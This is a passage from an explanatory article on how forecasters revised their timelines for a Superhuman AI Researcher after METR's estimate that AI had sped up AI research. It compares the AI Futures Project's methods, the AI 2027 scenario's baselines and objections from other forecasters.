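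A forecaster also has to choose between the observed acceleration and the acceleration attributable to AI. Extending the recent trend in scores requires only the observed pace, whatever its cause. A simulation of how AI speeds up research requires the AI-attributable figure, because the simulation calculates AI's contribution itself, and using the observed figure would attribute gains from other sources to AI.

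### The AI Futures Project's November update

The AI Futures Project used METR's findings in both ways. In its update of November 10, 2026, it took them to imply that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, a figure consistent with several ways of combining METR's acceleration of 2 with its AI share of 80%. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the project's model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

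Lifland and colleagues focused on a milestone they call the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point when a company would choose AI researchers working without humans over the world's best human researchers working without AI. The definition therefore includes a no-AI baseline. They tried six approaches.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend AI's recent gains in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
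| Extend self-reported labor speedup exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how far AI has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speedup per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs that match a speedup of 1.7 | February 2027 |

"Research taste" is skill at choosing which experiments to run. The earlier method assumes that it keeps improving at its recent rate, so AI's help is not counted twice. The two dates differ because one allows for uncertainty in the model's parameters. In the fourth row, the December date applies if staff reports of their own speedup are accurate, and the July date applies if AI automated nothing meaningful until twelve months ago. A later start to automation implies that AI's help has grown faster.

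The AI Futures Model is the project's simulation of AI development. The project ran it many times with its existing settings and kept only the runs that reached an AI-attributable speedup of about 1.7 in November 2026. The median date in those runs was February 2027. This is earlier than the straight-line date partly because the simulation lets automation speed up research further, and partly because AI in those runs already had better research taste by September 2026, typically about as good as a median researcher's. Also requiring a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026 moved the date later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months was slower than the growth in most of the runs first kept.

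February 2027 deserves less weight than the model's detail might suggest. The forecasters had thought a speedup of 1.7 very unlikely by this date, so the remaining runs come from the extreme end of the model's predictions. Discarding the other runs corrects the model if its range of settings was sound and reality fell at one end of that range, but it doesn't help if the model describes research wrongly. The forecasters looked for reasons their model had missed the acceleration but reached no strong conclusions.

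Most of the methods also use data from Anthropic, including its benchmark index, its staff's reports and its automation figures, so an error in METR's or Anthropic's measurements could shift several dates at once. The methods' rough agreement on 2027 is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among six independent forecasts would be.

The forecasters combined these results with their own judgment. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. Before the update, Kokotajlo, the most bullish, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also put a 35% to 65% chance on AI surpassing top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They named METR's report as the biggest influence on their forecasts.

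### "Five months ahead" of AI 2027

Lifland and colleagues also concluded that a speedup of 1.7 was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which implies that the scenario reached that level around April 2027. In August they had judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Both statements can be true, because the five-month lead refers only to AI's acceleration of research.

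Two speedup multipliers can be compared only if they use the same baseline. The scenario's side panel measures speedup relative to the AI of 2023, and by its figures, newer AI was already speeding up research by a factor of about 1.1 during METR's reference period. If the 1.7 covers only the speedup added since that period, the total speedup relative to the AI of 2023 is 1.7 × 1.1, or about 1.87.

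This correction would lengthen the lead. The panel gave 1.30 for December 2025, and reaching 1.7 by April 2027 requires growth of about 1.7% a month. At that rate, going from 1.7 to 1.87 takes almost six months, which would put Anthropic about eleven months ahead. The extra lead would be shorter if the scenario's multiplier was rising faster by 2027, or if the comparison used the scenario authors' timelines models, which allow AI from 2024 as well. The factor of 1.1 is also the scenario authors' guess about how much AI was helping, not a measurement.

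The two figures may also measure different quantities, because *AI 2027*'s multiplier applies to software progress and METR's estimate applies to overall progress. If software accounts for two-thirds of overall progress, the share Greenblatt uses, an overall speedup of 1.7 requires a software speedup of about 2.05. Comparing the 1.7 directly with the scenario's multiplier would therefore also understate the lead.

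Both corrections matter less than METR's uncertainty. At the low end of METR's range, AI's factor is about 1.2. The panel gave 1.21 for August 2025, so Anthropic would be fifteen months behind the scenario instead of five months ahead. Converting to software progress first raises the factor to 1.3 and reduces the lag to eleven months. METR's central estimate suggests a lead, but Anthropic could also be about a year behind within METR's range.

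### Earlier automation or a self-sustaining acceleration

A date for full automation doesn't settle what happens afterwards. Davidson considers METR's report strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence, even if the supply of computing power stays fixed.

Suppose AI has just taken over all research, and its first major improvement takes twelve months. If each improvement makes the next one take 0.8 times as long, ten improvements take about four and a half years. If each makes the next take 1.2 times as long, because the problems get harder more quickly than the AI gets better, ten improvements take about 26 years. Evidence that automation will come in 2027 instead of 2030 makes the start of either sequence three years earlier, but it doesn't show which one will follow.

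Davidson breaks the feedback loop into three links: more capable AI supplies more research labor, more labor increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. The first link now looks much stronger to Davidson than it did before, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large increase in labor.

The second link depends on whether labor can advance research without more computing power. Davidson reasons that the slower-growing input does not always limit how fast research advances, because labor had already sped up progress about twofold while compute grew no faster than before. Compute could still become a bottleneck later. Some methods may also work only in large models, so research could slow if companies could not keep enlarging their training runs.

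METR's finding only partly supports this reasoning, because it covers only *training* compute. If compute for experiments grew faster than usual, as Tadepalli argues, then both inputs sped up, and the acceleration would be compatible with a strong bottleneck. Testing the second link would require measuring the acceleration with research compute held on its old trend.

Davidson thinks the third link is a little stronger than before, because progress had also become easier, and that people who doubt that AI caused the acceleration should revise this link upward by more. If more labor did not make progress faster, each unit of effort must have achieved more. But that gain may have come from a new method that researchers can exploit only once, and then it would be weak evidence of how much future effort will achieve.

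This distinction matters for interpreting the AI Futures Project's use of Davidson's toy model. The model predicts superintelligence in about a year only if better software can sustain the acceleration by itself, an assumption that Davidson thinks "could go either way". Even if the assumption is false, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, and thinks the world could not handle that either.

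### Forecasters who moved less

Other forecasters accept that progress has sped up but conclude less from it. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely endorsed METR's findings at first but grew less comfortable with them. One objection concerns the step from AI that surpasses human researchers to AI that surpasses experts in nearly everything. The AI Futures Model treats that step as another milestone of AI research, but many people with longer timelines think it depends on something research cannot speed up much, such as collecting data in other fields. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks inside an AI company, so its report gives them no reason to change their minds.

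Tadepalli also partly credits experiment compute. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling experiment compute from its trend level would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, with no extra help from AI.

Tadepalli, who had earlier used a labor acceleration of 7 to account for METR's result, also finds the staff's reports of their own speedup implausible. A company with that acceleration should rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, than lose its AI. The 98% follows from the rule that making staff 7 times as fast is worth about as much as having 49 times as many. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree to either trade, and suggests that asking for multiples invites high answers, since someone who reports being 12 times as productive might not claim to be 1,100% more productive.

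OpenAI asked its researchers about such trades. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that both answers imply a labor acceleration of about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by a factor of only 1.10 to 1.12.

However, the 1.3 and the 7 have different baselines. OpenAI's researchers compared today's AI with GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, so their answers leave out whatever GPT-5.2 contributed. If GPT-5.2 made them 1.5 times as fast as they were without AI, their full speedup is about 2. For the full speedup to be 7, GPT-5.2 alone would have had to make them about 5.4 times as fast, which is hard to believe. Tadepalli's objection therefore still holds after this correction, at least if the two companies get similar benefits from AI.

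The correction matters more for some forecasts than for others. An estimate of how close OpenAI is to an Automated Coder should use the figure of about 2, because that endpoint is measured against a no-AI baseline. A figure of 1.3 is closer to right for explaining why progress has accelerated since October 2025, because only the AI help added since then could have raised the pace above that of METR's reference period.

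Tadepalli's last piece of evidence is that Google DeepMind's newest Gemini models caught up on public benchmarks. DeepMind had seemed to be falling behind, and its internal models were presumably weaker than those of OpenAI and Anthropic, so catching up should have been difficult if better internal AI were now the main source of progress. This evidence is suggestive at best, because DeepMind could have gained from ideas developed elsewhere, and Tadepalli accepts that it may still trail in unreleased models.

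dprkay, the LessWrong commenter who fitted a jump and a faster trend to METR's chart, thinks the pace has probably reached about twice the old one only recently, after running at around 1.5 times for much of 2026. That history would suggest continuing acceleration, but the commenter doubts that some of the inputs can keep growing. The heaviest-using tenth of OpenAI's researchers were each using at least $7,500 worth of AI a day by mid-August, about double the figure five weeks earlier. Even if the true cost is a tenth of that, only a few more doublings are affordable. RL may already take so much of the training compute that its share cannot double again. Hiring also contributed: two of the eleven Anthropic researchers METR quoted mentioned it, and one called it the biggest factor.

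In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows development. Mowshowitz had already expected rapid progress because of the companies' own statements, and so needed only a minor update after METR's report. Mowshowitz thinks people making a large update are mostly correcting an earlier failure to update, and that some are going too far by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default.

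Small differences in acceleration can also greatly change a forecast. If a milestone is 150 index points away and the current pace is 30 points a year, reaching it takes five years at a steady pace, 2.7 years if the pace grows by half each year, and 2.2 years if it doubles each year. A year of noisy scores can't reliably distinguish these cases, even if everyone agrees on the baseline and the current pace.
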